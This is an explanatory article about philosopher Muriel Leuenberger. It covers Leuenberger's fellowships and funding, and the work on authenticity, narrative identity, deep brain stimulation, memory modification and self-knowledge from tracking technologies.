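# Muriel Leuenberger: career and philosophical work on identity, authenticity and technology

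## What posts has Muriel Leuenberger held, and who funded them?

Muriel Leuenberger is a philosopher at the University of Zurich who works on neuroethics, the ethics of AI and the philosophy of mind. Leuenberger completed a doctorate at the University of Basel in 2021, spent two years at Oxford and has worked in Zurich since August 2023. Most of Leuenberger's publications are about what happens to a person's identity when a technology changes or describes that person. These technologies include electrodes in the brain, fitness trackers, profiling algorithms and AI companions, which are conversational systems that companies offer as friends or romantic partners.

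"Identity" here means the features that characterize a person, as Leuenberger specifies in a 2022 paper on altering memories. Philosophers often use the word for a different question, such as whether the person who wakes up tomorrow is the one who went to bed tonight. A treatment could leave no doubt that the patient is still the same human being and yet change much of what made that patient recognizable to friends, or to themselves.

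Neuroethics is the branch of ethics that deals with brain science and interventions on the brain. A standard case is deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that stimulate chosen areas of the brain. Such treatments can alter mood and personality, and Leuenberger begins one paper by observing that these changes can disconcert patients, their families and their caregivers. Neuroethicists ask what, if anything, has gone wrong in such cases.

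Authenticity means being true to oneself, but philosophers disagree about what that self is. Essentialists think each person has a true self that they must discover and then live out. Others think people create themselves through their choices. If a lawyer quits to become a carpenter, an essentialist would say the lawyer discovered who they had been all along, while someone who holds the other view would say the lawyer became someone new by choosing to. Leuenberger's account allows for both self-discovery and self-creation.

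Narrative identity is who a person is, as constituted by their self-narrative, the evolving and largely implicit story through which they connect and interpret the events of their life. Two people may go through the same bankruptcy, and one comes to see it as the start of a better life while the other sees it as proof of incompetence. On the narrative view, that difference is part of who they are. Leuenberger ties authenticity closely to this idea, as is clear from the titles of two early articles listed on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers: "In Defense of Narrative Authenticity" (2020) and "Why Authenticity Hinges on Narrative Identity" (2021).

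### Posts and funders

The dates below come mainly from the CV on Leuenberger's staff page at the University of Zurich. A dash means the CV lists no funder for that entry.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2010 – July 2013 | BSc in nanoscience | University of Basel | – |
| Oct 2013 – May 2016 | MA in philosophy of science and technology | Technical University of Munich | – |
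| Mar 2017 – June 2021 | PhD in philosophy | University of Basel | SNSF Doc.CH, then a Basel junior researcher grant (Sept 2020 – May 2021) |
| June – Dec 2018 | Research stay during the PhD | University of Illinois at Chicago | – |
| Aug 2021 – July 2023 | Postdoctoral fellow | Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics | SNSF Postdoc.Mobility |
| Aug 2023 – June 2024 | Postdoctoral fellow | Center for Ethics, University of Zurich | SNSF Return Grant |
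| July 2024 – Aug 2025 | Postdoctoral fellow | Digital Society Initiative (DSI) and Department of Philosophy, University of Zurich | DSI Bridge Postdoc Fellowship |
| Since Sept 2025 | Postdoctoral fellow | University of Zurich | SNSF Ambizione |

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), a public body, funded most of these posts. The Oxford and Zurich jobs were successive, though old web pages can suggest that they overlapped. The University of Zurich's online DSI profile still describes the Bridge fellowship in the present tense, although it ended in August 2025, and the Oxford centre's blog still introduces Leuenberger as a fellow.

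Leuenberger's first degree was in nanoscience at Basel, an interdisciplinary program in physics, chemistry and biology. A master's degree on science and technology then led to philosophy. This route probably helps explain why Leuenberger's later work begins more often with a device or a treatment than with a puzzle in the philosophical literature.

### The Basel doctorate

Leuenberger won one of 25 awards in the Doc.CH round that closed on 10 September 2016, according to the SNSF's *Doc.CH* list of recipients. The scheme was for people who wanted to write a thesis in the humanities or social sciences in Switzerland on a subject of their own choice, as the SNSF's *Doc.CH in the humanities and social sciences* (2016) explains. Many other doctoral students are paid to work on a professor's project and take their topic from it. In the previous round, in March 2016, the SNSF received 102 applications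 and made 26 awards.

The project was titled "Authenticity, Narrative and Neural Modification". According to the University of Basel's project record of the same name, Leuenberger planned to work out what authenticity is, partly through the history of the concept, then survey the methods for modifying the brain, and finally ask which of them support or threaten authenticity. The SNSF funding was to run from March 2017 to the end of August 2020. A second grant under the same title, from the University of Basel's own research fund for "Excellent Junior Researchers", covered September 2020 to May 2021. Leuenberger finished the doctorate the month after that grant ended.

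Leuenberger's doctoral supervisor was Markus Wild, who leads the theoretical philosophy group at Basel and has written on the minds of animals in early modern thought. Wild's CV (2026) lists Leuenberger as one of five completed doctoral students with Doc.CH grants. The other four worked on varied subjects: Matthieu Queloz on the origins of concepts, Deborah Mühlebach on derogatory language, Michael O'Leary on the formats of animal thought, and Nico Müller on Kantian respect for animals.

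Leuenberger's work does overlap with Queloz's, though. Queloz's project was about the genealogical method, which explains a concept by asking how people came to have it and what it does for them. Leuenberger's plan opened with a genealogy of authenticity, and in 2021 the journal *Philosophy* published Leuenberger's genealogy of the essentialist version. In a 2025 commentary on an article by Queloz about AI and the systematicity of truth, Leuenberger argued against personalized AI moral advisors.

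### Oxford

Early in 2021, before finishing the thesis, Leuenberger applied for the SNSF *Postdoc.Mobility* grant that led to Oxford. The scheme pays for researchers from Switzerland to work abroad after the doctorate. The SNSF's list for the round of 1 February 2021 has 200 recipients, and those on the ordinary grant have hosts in places such as Berkeley, Vienna and Cape Town. A related grant, labelled "Return CH", is for fellows whose hosts are Swiss universities. The two grants largely explain why Leuenberger's early career went from a doctorate in Switzerland to two years abroad, and then to eleven months in Zurich on a Return Grant.

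In the Oxford project, "Neuroimaging, Personal Digital Records and the Narrative Self", Leuenberger turned from studying treatments that alter the brain to studying technologies that give people information about themselves.

The host was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a research center that the university's Faculty of Philosophy set up in 2003 and that the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education, a Japanese charity, supports. Practical ethics applies moral philosophy to actual decisions, above all in medicine. The center is large for its field, and its staff published 147 journal articles in the year covered by its *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024). Roger Crisp became director in August 2022, halfway through Leuenberger's stay. In the report, he announces that the foundation and the university had agreed to establish a larger Uehiro Oxford Institute, outside any single faculty,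 from October 2024, by which time Leuenberger had left.

Leuenberger's title on the center's blog is "Hosted Research Fellow". The Swiss grant funded the position, and the center provided the setting and colleagues.

### Zurich

Leuenberger returned to Switzerland in August 2023 to work at the University of Zurich's Center for Ethics on an eleven-month grant. Leuenberger then applied in the November 2023 round of Ambizione, the SNSF's scheme for a first independent project. In the meantime, the DSI offered another way to stay.

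The DSI, a unit of the University of Zurich, brings together researchers from different disciplines who study digitalization and its effects on society and scholarship. The university's *DSI Bridge Postdoc Call* (2023), the third and last in the series, sets out the terms of the DSI's Bridge positions. Each position came with up to CHF 780,000 over four years for the fellow's salary and for a doctoral student, research materials or both. Applicants needed an interdisciplinary project and a letter from a possible partner at one of Zurich's other universities, which teach applied sciences, the arts and education. The positions were meant to let early-career researchers run a small research group without teaching or management duties.

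The sum covers little more than one postdoc and one doctoral student for four years. *FAQs* (Prohaska and Christen, 2023) lists the full cost of a postdoc as CHF 118,000 a year and that of a doctoral student as CHF 232,000 over four years. Together they would cost CHF 704,000, leaving CHF 76,000 for everything else. The post also offered limited security, as the university renewed the contract year by year and offered no tenure track. Fellows were expected to win outside funding while they held the post.

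Leuenberger's Bridge project was about how virtual reality and generative AI might affect meaning in life, a value that many philosophers treat as distinct from both self-interest and morality. In spring 2024 the University of Zurich advertised a four-year doctoral position on the project, starting that August. Under the Bridge rules, a professor had to be the student's main supervisor, and the student's funding would remain available even if the fellow moved to a new post.

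Leuenberger won outside funding in August 2024, about a month into the Bridge fellowship, when the SNSF announced the results of the Ambizione round to which Leuenberger had applied the previous November. Ambizione grants are for young researchers who want to lead their own project at a Swiss institution, usually for four years. According to the SNSF's *Ambizione call 2023* (2024), 490 people applied, 188 reached the interview stage and 92 won grants. The success rate was about the same in the humanities and social sciences, where 34 of 177 applications succeeded. Fourteen of the winning projects went to the University of Zurich, seven of them in its Faculty of Arts and Humanities, according to the university's *SNSF AMBIZIONE 2023* notice.

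The SNSF's *Ambizione* (2024) announcement gives an average of CHF 820,000 per grant, based on 92 grants totalling CHF 75.7 million. This average is a poor guide to the amount Leuenberger received because it covers different fields, and a laboratory project in the life sciences has costs that a philosopher does not.

The same announcement lists Leuenberger's project as one of three examples and describes it as research on virtual reality and generative AI "to study the meaning of life". That wording is a little off, because the meaning *of* life concerns why there is life at all, or what it is for. Leuenberger studies meaning *in* life, which individual people can have more or less of, and asks whether these technologies increase or reduce it.

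Most of the 92 projects were due to begin in autumn 2024, but Leuenberger spent a total of fourteen months on the Bridge fellowship and switched to Ambizione in September 2025. The subject did not change with the funder. The current project is called "Meaning in Life in the Digital Society", the same title used in the 2024 advertisement for a doctoral student. On the usual four-year term, the grant would last until the summer of 2029. The post is a fixed-term research job, like every other job Leuenberger has held since the doctorate.

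### Co-authors, talks and teaching

Funding of this sort goes to individuals with their own research plans, and Leuenberger's publications fit that pattern. The list has 15 journal articles and three book chapters from 2021 to 2026, and the 2020 article on narrative authenticity brings the total to 19. Leuenberger wrote most of them alone, which is normal in philosophy but much less so in bioethics, where teams are common. The clear exception is *‘A life of our own’* (Iftode, Zorilă and colleagues, 2023), which argues that authenticity is more than a condition for autonomy and lists Leuenberger as the last of four authors. Leuenberger has also joined a much larger group of authors for a paper on relational norms between people and AI systems.

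At Oxford, Leuenberger wrote a series of blog posts with Hazem Zohny and Mette Høeg on the ethics of simulated worlds. Their example was the film *Don't Worry Darling*, in which a woman discovers that her life as a 1950s-style housewife is a simulation her husband has forced her into. In her contribution, Leuenberger asks whether someone with a simulated body and altered memories could still be true to themselves, or might even be truer to themselves without the constraints of reality. Høeg also organized a conference on consciousness at the center in March 2023.

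Several of the Oxford posts were first drafts of longer articles. The one on simulation became a short article in *Think*, as did a post on whether a notorious liar can be authentic, which used Boris Johnson and Donald Trump as examples. A post on self-tracking has the same title as a 22-page article published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024. Other posts stand alone. In one, Leuenberger argues that philosophical positions often grow out of personal experience and character, even when they look technical and detached, and cites care ethics and the philosophy of pregnancy as fields that advanced once more women entered the discipline.

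Leuenberger has also spoken to general audiences. OxTalks, Oxford's events listing, includes a 45-minute lunchtime session on authenticity and brain interventions in June 2022 and a longer one on neuroethics that November. A later online talk for PhilTechTalks, *The value of authenticity for meaning in life*, linked the older theme of authenticity to the newer one of meaning in life. The popular science site Live Science has an author page for Leuenberger.

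Leuenberger has little teaching on record, as one would expect of research fellowships. In autumn 2024 Leuenberger was the only named lecturer on a DSI course that met at irregular intervals, according to an earlier version of the University of Zurich staff page. In autumn 2026 Leuenberger was one of eleven lecturers who shared a Monday afternoon course. Another was Markus Christen, who co-wrote the rules for the Bridge fellowship.

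## Can a brain treatment make someone less themselves?

Leuenberger argues that a brain treatment can make someone less themselves, but that the size of the change matters less than how the patient can explain it. A bereavement may change someone more than an electrode does, but the patient with the electrode may be left with an explanation that contains no reasons. Leuenberger developed this view in the last months of the Basel doctorate, then asked a related question about treatments that would alter memories.

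### How a change loses its meaning

Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, starts from personal meaning, which is what an event is worth to the person who lives through it. Winning a tennis tournament means a great deal to a player who has trained for it all her life and hopes to turn professional. A complete record of her muscle contractions would not capture this meaning, which comes from her intentions, beliefs and history, and from how her self-narrative connects them. Some events have no such meaning of their own. A car crash, for example, expresses nobody's values and matters to the driver only through the plans it ruins or prompts.

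People usually explain their behavior by giving reasons, but they sometimes point to biochemical causes instead. Someone who snaps at a friend may blame the friend or a missed lunch. Leuenberger uses the example of being "hangry" to show that biochemical explanations are ordinary and often a relief. If the anger was only hunger, there is nothing to work out about the friendship, but the anger also loses its meaning.

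Other philosophers had worried that such explanations leave gaps in a life story. Suppose someone says that life came to seem worth living because a drug blocked more of their serotonin transporters. Hoffman, the philosopher who gave this example, thought that such accounts make it harder to construct a self-narrative. Leuenberger disagrees, because the drug's effect explains the change and the story is therefore still coherent. On her view, coherence is necessary for meaning but not sufficient, and this story lacks any sense that the new outlook was a response to something in the person's life.

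Brain treatments lend themselves to this kind of explanation because they bypass the patient's thinking. If a book changes a reader's values, its content helps explain why the reader adopted those values and not others. Even a disease can lead to changes that make sense given who the person was. After Parkinson's disease upended his life, the actor Michael J. Fox started a research foundation and wrote books. But an electrode acts on neurons regardless of the patient's past or plans, and the surgery doesn't explain why a patient developed one new taste and not another.

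Leuenberger's main example is Helmut Dubiel, who received deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease and developed depression as a side effect. After a year, an adjustment to the voltage and polarity of the electrodes lifted the depression within a second. Friends he phoned thought he had fallen in love. Dubiel was fascinated, but he also wrote in his memoir: "Frightening and also somehow humiliating was the banality of the process." He had taken his sadness to be about something, and a button had removed it. Nothing else in the room could have cheered him up, so the only explanation that made sense was the electrodes. On Leuenberger's reading, his sadness had turned from a meaningful response to a meaningful situation into a defective state of his neurons.

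Dubiel's depression was a side effect of the treatment, so the biochemical explanation may have been correct, and the meaning he lost may have rested on a mistake. In other patients, a fast cure would not prove that the sadness had no reasons. A painkiller can stop the pain of a broken wrist without healing the bone. Neither point refutes Leuenberger's claim, which concerns the explanation that comes to mind. But the two points suggest that a clinician could help some patients just by telling them that a quick recovery does not settle what their sadness was about.

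### Five treatments compared

According to Leuenberger, how strongly a treatment encourages the biochemical explanation depends on four factors. A dash in the table means the paper does not assess that factor for that treatment.

| Treatment | Speed of change | Transparency of the causal chain | Patient's involvement | Acute experience | Pull towards a biochemical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
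| DBS | Can be instant | High: a wire in the brain emits a current | Low | None that explains the change | Strong |
| Prozac (antidepressant) | Gradual, about 3–4 weeks | Low: the drug works out of sight | Repeated, usually a daily decision to take it | None | Weaker than with DBS |
| Ritalin (ADHD drug) | 30 minutes to an hour; wears off after 3–4 hours | Low, as with other drugs | High: several decisions a day, sometimes for one particular event | None | Strong, but softened by the patient's choices |
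| Psychedelics | – | Low: how they work is still unclear | The patient's own mind processes the experience | Powerful | Weak |
| Psychotherapy | – | Brain chemistry usually stays out of view | High: therapy works through beliefs and intentions | – | Weakest |

The speed of a change matters because people rarely change their goals or outlook in half an hour without a major cause. Prozac works gradually, so a patient can explain the change partly by the drug and partly by reasons. They can say that the drug corrected a distorted view of the world and that they then saw life was worth living. With psychedelics, the experience itself can give the patient a reason to change, even though a drug produced it. For example, a patient can say that a deep sense of connection to other people made their own worries seem smaller.

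Transparency is probably the weakest of the four factors. Leuenberger accepts that complex processes underlie DBS and claims only that a layperson can picture a wire more easily than a molecule in the bloodstream. DBS also leaves a device in the head and chest that can remind patients of its influence, and some have described feeling like a robot. But Leuenberger cites a study in which most patients hardly noticed the implant.

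### When the loss is harmless

If a treatment stops a tremor, no meaning is lost, because the tremor never had any. The same can be true for a patient who already sees their depression as an effect of the illness. Treatment may then feel like a return to normal, and the patient's feelings may seem more their own. Some people in psychotherapy also benefit from learning about the biology of their disorder, because they blame themselves less.

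Prozac relieved the depression of Sam, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, but it also made him less abrasive and ended his interest in pornographic videos. Sam had defended these traits for years as part of who he was, and now they looked like symptoms. He had not agreed to give them up, and he had little time to find other things to define himself by. Leuenberger adds that a patient who has had to reclassify one trait as a product of brain chemistry may start to wonder whether their love for their spouse is one too. Families can also disagree with the patient about which changes are the patient's own and which were caused by the device.

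Patients can recover some of the meaning through the decision to have treatment. As the philosopher Marya Schechtman suggested, someone who chose DBS after fighting depression for years can tell a story about that choice. The stimulation is still only a physical cause, but it is now part of the person's plan. This is easier with Ritalin, since a student can take it for one exam and decide differently the next day. New traits can also become familiar and gain their own meaning over time. Leuenberger wants clinicians to warn patients about a possible loss of meaning, and considers this risk a reason to prefer psychotherapy or psychedelics where there is a real choice.

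### Changing memories

Loss of meaning differs from loss of authenticity, which *Losing Meaning* mostly leaves aside. In *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, Leuenberger (2022) examines how authenticity could be affected by techniques that would erase, dampen or rewrite memories. Most of these techniques did not exist. Propranolol, a beta-blocker, had reduced the stress that some memories cause when people took it shortly before or after the event, but researchers could not replicate the effect when people took it much later. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on and off, had altered memories only in animals. Leuenberger therefore listed the properties the techniques might have and assessed each one.

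The assessment uses what Leuenberger calls a "dual-basis, process view" of authenticity. "Dual-basis" means that authenticity involves both self-discovery and self-creation. A shy man cannot just decide to stop being shy and has to acknowledge that he is, but he still has choices about what to do with his life. "Process view" means that authenticity depends on how a person changes. On the alternative, a conservation view, it depends on whether certain core traits have survived. Leuenberger objects that this implies a thoroughly bad person should stay bad. The process view also handles manipulation better. If a hypnotist makes you dislike apples, the dislike is inauthentic even though apples were never central to who you are.

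Leuenberger had introduced the underlying account in *In Defense of Narrative Authenticity* (2020), a response to two earlier articles on DBS, and returned to the theme in a three-page piece, *Why Authenticity Hinges on Narrative Identity* (2021). On this account, an authentic person needs a self-narrative that is sustainable, meaning that it fits the facts of their life without constant rationalizing, and that depicts a well-defined person. A woman who thinks of herself as helpful but never helps anyone fails the first condition. A man fails the second if he believes he is a great novelist who has not written a masterpiece only because of bad luck, since nobody, including him, can tell whether he is one.

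These tests have an odd consequence for liars, the subject of one of Leuenberger's short articles. A man who boasts of a career he never had can be authentic if he knows that he is lying and why, but he is inauthentic if he has come to believe the boast. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind much of the true-self tradition, demanded honesty towards others as well as oneself, whereas Leuenberger requires only the latter. This is a rather thin sense of being genuine, but it does separate authenticity from being a good person.

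Leuenberger uses the example of Liz, taken from the philosopher Alexandre Erler, to show that the effect of memory modification on authenticity depends on the details. Classmates bullied Liz at school, and as an adult she founded an anti-bullying campaign. If she erases her memory of the facts of the bullying, she still cares about the campaign but no longer knows one of the reasons why. Her story makes less sense, and she becomes less authentic. If she loses only the mental images and the felt sadness, she can still explain herself and little changes. Erasing the memory just after leaving school would have affected her authenticity less, because fewer later decisions would have depended on it. Remembering that she used the technique would also help, because she could at least account for the gap.

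Erasing a memory of something one did is often worse than erasing a memory of something one suffered. Lady Macbeth's part in the king's murder shows what she values and what she is capable of, so she would lose something that defines her if she erased the memory. A victim can more easily treat the event as something that merely happened. Memory modification could also make a person more authentic. Someone whose trauma leaves her too exhausted to help anyone might, after treatment, become the helpful person she takes herself to be.

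Leuenberger also applies the account to R.B., a man whose memories stopped feeling like his own after an accident. He could picture himself studying with friends, but it was as if someone else had described the scene to him. Leuenberger concludes that this does not directly threaten his authenticity, because he knows the facts and his story is accurate. Many people would hesitate to agree, since R.B. feels no ownership of his past. Leuenberger does concede that these memories no longer shape his experience the way other memories do, and that his condition may cause other problems for identity.

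The label "process view" also fits the analysis only partly, because what Liz forgets matters at least as much as how she forgets it. Leuenberger's view differs from a conservation view in that she protects no particular trait and values a memory according to how much it helps to explain.

Leuenberger also worries about the social effects of easier self-change. It would let the shy man become genuinely outgoing for the sake of a job, but it would put the burden of change on him when it might be better to change what employers reward.

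### What the idea of a true self is for

Many people, including patients, talk as if they had a fixed inner essence, which is puzzling if there is no such thing. In *What is the Point of Being Your True Self?* (2021), Leuenberger explains this belief by the purpose it serves. Basic human practices require people to have fairly steady characteristics, modern life made it harder to stay steady, and the idea of a true self helps people to do so. This gives Leuenberger a reason to take the idea seriously without accepting the psychology behind it. But the explanation fits poorly with the process view, because an ideal that serves to keep people the same is a poor guide to when they may change.

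Bioethicists have often treated authenticity as one of the conditions a choice must meet to be autonomous, where autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself. Iftode, Leuenberger and their colleagues argue that authenticity is a value in its own right, with several layers of meaning, some of which can conflict with autonomy. Leuenberger's own account allows for such a conflict. A person might autonomously adopt a strict principle and then suppress everything in themselves that does not fit it, resulting in a self-narrative that is not sustainable.

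### Rival accounts

Leuenberger takes much of this framework from Schechtman, who holds that people must be able to explain their self-narratives and that the narratives must fit reality. Pugh (2020) reports in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* that Schechtman thinks DBS can threaten identity because patients may be unable to explain a change in their motives as part of their own development. Françoise Baylis, a bioethicist who thinks people form their identities in their relationships, replies that the patient's consent to treatment is a sufficient explanation.

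In *I Am Who I Am* (2011), Baylis argues that the claim that deep brain stimulation (DBS) threatens identity is false, misdirected or trivially true. It is false because identities always change, and misdirected because the real threat comes from discriminatory attitudes towards people with disabilities. It is trivially true if any dramatic event counts as a threat. Leuenberger has a good answer to the charge of triviality. Parkinson's disease may disrupt a life as much as DBS does, but a patient can usually respond to the disease for reasons, whereas the current acts on the patient directly. Leuenberger has less to say about discrimination, because *Losing Meaning* treats identity as an internal story that other people affect only indirectly.

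De Haan and colleagues, who studied DBS patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, object in *Becoming more oneself?* that both Baylis and Schechtman offer too little ground for questioning the story a patient tells. Leuenberger's demand for accuracy gives some ground, because it makes a self-narrative less authentic if the patient insists, against good evidence, that nothing has changed. But it gives no ground for questioning the story of a patient who accurately describes a drastic change and is delighted with it.

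Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) argue in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* that a person's true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together. A radical change is authentic if it makes sense in light of values the person already held. Scrooge can authentically stop being a miser because he already dreaded dying alone and despised. They contrast two effects of deep brain stimulation. A 70-year-old man developed sexual urges that he could not control and did not want, but his values were intact, so he could weigh the urges against the relief from Parkinson's symptoms. A patient whom stimulation makes apathetic may agree to continue only because he has stopped caring, so his doctors should give that agreement less weight.

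This distinction is more useful than anything in Leuenberger's account for a doctor deciding whether to rely on a patient's consent. It is less useful for someone like Dubiel, who was shaken even though his values may not have changed. Like Leuenberger, Pugh and colleagues expect talk therapy to produce more intelligible changes than drugs or electrodes do.

Leuenberger has since moved away from looking for a single verdict, and now holds that a technology can make someone more authentic in one respect and less in another, and that ethicists need to say which kind of authenticity is worth having. Pugh discusses Shaun Gallagher's pattern theory, on which the self includes not only stories but also behavior, emotion and the body. Leuenberger has written a book chapter on a narrative version of this theory. Such broad theories can account for more of the effects of DBS, but Pugh points out that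 they do not show which effects matter morally.

### Does DBS change personality at all?

Much of this debate goes back to three papers from the early 2000s, based on interviews with Parkinson's patients, some of whom said they no longer felt like themselves. In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020) defend their earlier finding that theoretical articles on the subject had multiplied while primary studies remained scarce. They warn that patients may refuse a useful implant because of fears that ethicists have spread without good evidence. They still regard possible personality changes as a critical ethical concern.

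Better measurement would help, but standard questionnaires may be too coarse. Pugh cites a study of 27 Parkinson's patients in which interviews revealed important changes that personality scales had missed. Even when a change is clear, it may result from the progress of the disease or the difficulty of adjusting to life without symptoms.

The literature still had little data in 2025. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 texts from the previous decade. Of these, 65 were literature reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, 10 were qualitative interview studies and 2 had quantitative data. The review covers magnetic stimulation and brain–computer interfaces as well as DBS. Because it selected texts that discuss ethics, it is a better guide to what ethicists rely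 on than to everything clinicians have measured.

Leuenberger's central distinction does not depend on these numbers. If only reasons give events meaning directly, that is true however many patients change. Leuenberger notes that the argument does not require unwanted side effects, because it also applies when doctors use DBS to treat depression and intend to change the patient's mood. The claims about Liz concern only what would follow if a technique worked in a certain way.

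The claims about real patients do need evidence, but the personality dispute would not supply most of it. A study could prove that DBS changes personality without showing how patients explain the change to themselves. To test the four factors, researchers would have to ask patients on different treatments why they think they changed and whether the answer troubles them. Leuenberger calls for research on patients' self-narratives but relies in the meantime on a memoir, a psychiatrist's case and scattered remarks from interviews. These sources are enough to show that a loss of meaning can happen, but they are weak support for steering patients towards psychotherapy or for a routine warning before surgery. Such a warning could frighten some people away from a treatment they need.

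## Should people let technology tell them who they are?

Leuenberger's Postdoc.Mobility project at Oxford was subtitled "How Different Kinds of Self-knowledge Alter the Self", according to the SNSF list of recipients. An electrode changes a patient by acting on the brain, but Leuenberger now asked whether a brain scan or a step count could change someone merely by informing them. In the articles that followed, Leuenberger argued that it can. Leuenberger thinks people have good reasons to use such information but should not let it settle who they are.

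Most of the debate about personal data concerns privacy, but *Track Thyself?* (Leuenberger 2024) focuses mostly on problems that arise when the information reaches the person it describes. The article gives four reasons to want self-knowledge. Self-knowledge helps people predict their own behavior and plan around it. It helps others, because someone who knows their own weaknesses is easier to rely on. Philosophers have also tied it to ideals such as responsibility, autonomy and authenticity. Finally, some think people have a duty to themselves to gain it. Kant held that this duty underlies all other moral duties, since people easily convince themselves that what they want is right.

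The fourth reason, a duty to oneself, is the most open to dispute, because people could seemingly release themselves from such a duty. In the blog version of the article, Leuenberger supports the duty with a borrowed argument that loving and respecting someone requires knowing them, and that nobody can avoid a close relationship with themselves. Leuenberger has since written an article on such duties, "Duties to the unified self" (2025). The other three reasons for self-knowledge would stand without the fourth.

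Not all self-knowledge is worth having; knowing the number of hairs on your head, for example, doesn't make you wiser. Leuenberger therefore adopts the philosopher Quassim Cassam's notion of substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of a person's character, values, abilities and emotions, and of what would make them happy. Pursuing even this kind can do more harm than good, for example if someone spends so long studying themselves that they neglect their friends.

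### Three kinds of self-knowledge

Impersonal self-knowledge is what people learn about themselves in the same way they learn about others, such as by watching what they do, asking a friend or reading a monitor. In Leuenberger's example, Mira thinks she dislikes hiking, goes on a hike and finds that she loves it.

Critical self-knowledge comes from making up one's mind. Mira might consider whether hiking is worth her time and decide to make it part of her life. She then knows something about herself that her decision made true. Leuenberger takes the distinction between impersonal and critical self-knowledge from the philosopher Neil Levy.

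Leuenberger's own addition is relational self-knowledge, which is a person's knowledge of how others see them and what others allow them to do. Many philosophers already held that other people partly make us who we are, but according to Leuenberger they had not applied this to self-knowledge. For example, a job applicant may be well suited to a post and still need to know that the employer's software rates them as unsuitable.

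Leuenberger argues that even a wrong rating can shape who an applicant is, because what people end up doing is part of who they are, and others control some of it. A woman in Afghanistan who cannot go to university is as intelligent as she would be elsewhere, but she will not become a doctor. This argument is convincing for decisions that shape a career. It would be implausible for a pizza shop's customer profile, but Leuenberger limits the claim to systems that affect people's opportunities or the important concepts they use to define themselves.

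### What the technologies can supply

*Track Thyself?* compares algorithmic profiling, which infers a person's traits, preferences or likely behavior from their data, with three technologies that measure the body. Two of the three are genetic tests and brain devices that companies sell directly to consumers.

| Technology | Impersonal self-knowledge | Critical self-knowledge | Relational self-knowledge |
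|---|---|---|---|
| Health and activity trackers | Fairly good for heart rate, temperature and sleep cycles, though much of it is trivial | Can help users keep resolutions they have made | Draw attention to whatever the device measures |
| Genetic tests | Ancestry, relatives and disease risk, with frequent false results | Probabilities are hard to take a stance on, but some users give their ancestry a personal meaning | Lead people to define heritage by genes instead of upbringing |
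| Consumer neurotechnology, such as headsets that record brain waves | Little evidence that the devices do what companies promise | Can make a trait seem fixed because it is "in the brain" | Could make the traits of a whole group look natural and unchangeable |
| Algorithmic profiling | Mostly things the user already knows, such as hobbies and politics | Hidden methods and unfamiliar categories | Can reveal how employers, courts and advertisers classify a person |

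Profiling does worst in the second column and best in the last, where accuracy matters least. Leuenberger cites a finding that women made up only 6% of the Facebook users who saw an advertisement for a mechanic's job. A woman who learns this knows more about the obstacles she would face as a mechanic, though nothing more about her talent for repairing cars. Leuenberger therefore wants companies and public bodies to disclose how they profile people, especially when the results influence decisions about them.

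Accuracy matters a great deal for impersonal self-knowledge, but technology is not equally accurate for everyone. Smartwatches have tracked the health of people with dark skin less effectively. In 2023 the testing company 23andMe could trace ancestry to more than 2,000 regions, of which 167 were in Africa and 164 in the United Kingdom alone. Better data could narrow such gaps.

Better data would help less with critical self-knowledge. Suppose a genetic test puts someone in a group of whom 40% will develop Alzheimer's disease. The figure may be accurate, but it describes people who share certain genes, and nobody can say how the rest of this person's life and body affects their own chances. They can hardly embrace or reject being 40% likely to fall ill. Advertising categories raise a different problem. Someone a company classes as a buyer of novelty sweaters doesn't know what belonging to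 that group means, because the group exists only in the database.

Leuenberger also worries that constant measurement makes identity look like something people can only discover, so that they take less responsibility for it. But Levy argues that people with an addiction may do better to treat it as a plain fact about themselves, because they then stop renegotiating whether to have a drink. Another worry is that people who rely on a device to detect stress will get worse at noticing it themselves, though the article offers no study to support this.

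### When the score and the sleeper disagree

A woman might wake up feeling rested and see that her watch has given her a sleep score of 52 out of 100. The watch may have a better record of her heart rate at 3 a.m. than she does, because she was asleep. But the score also reflects its maker's view of what good sleep is, and she is the better judge of whether she feels rested. She can accept the measurements without accepting the score. If she then decides that she wants to go to bed earlier, she has added critical self-knowledge. And if her employer sees the score, she has reason to know the score even if it is wrong.

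In *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity*, published two months after *Track Thyself?*, Leuenberger asks how a clash like this affects a self-narrative. The woman can dismiss the data as unreliable or adjust her picture of herself, but she has to be consistent. Leuenberger describes a man who trusts all his text messages except those that show he was less helpful than he thinks. This makes his self-narrative incoherent, and the woman's would be incoherent too if she believed the watch only after good nights.

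This idea rests on Marya Schechtman's "reality constraint", the requirement that a self-narrative agree with the basic facts that other people accept. Technology provides more evidence for checking a self-narrative against those facts. A man may remember making a witty remark at a party until a video proves that someone else made it. Recordings can also protect people from false stories that others tell about them. In 2020 a white woman in Central Park called the police and accused a Black birdwatcher of threatening her, and his recording showed that he had not.

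The more technology can check about a person, the less room it leaves for interpretation. If a man loses his temper at work, his friends might discuss whether he is overworked or had every right to be angry. Leuenberger predicts that if he wore a reliable stress monitor, they would discuss the monitor instead. This extends the argument of *Losing Meaning*, in which a biochemical explanation displaces a person's reasons. But the monitor would settle less than Leuenberger suggests. The man could be highly stressed and also right to be angry, and his friends could not learn from any reading which of these explained the outburst.

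Devices and apps also supply material for the story, including data such as body temperature and patterns such as a tendency to sleep badly. Leuenberger's most interesting examples are ready-made plots. An app called Smoke Free encourages users to imagine themselves as people who have overcome an addiction and found inner strength. Technology can also change which facts seem worth including in the story. Few people knew their daily step count a few decades ago, but some now plan their evenings around it.

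Leuenberger builds here on Emily Postan (2020), who argued that information from neurotechnologies can help or hinder people in forming a coherent self-narrative that they can live with. Leuenberger, who also reviewed Postan's later book *Embodied Narratives*, extends the idea from information about the body to messages, photographs and online profiles.

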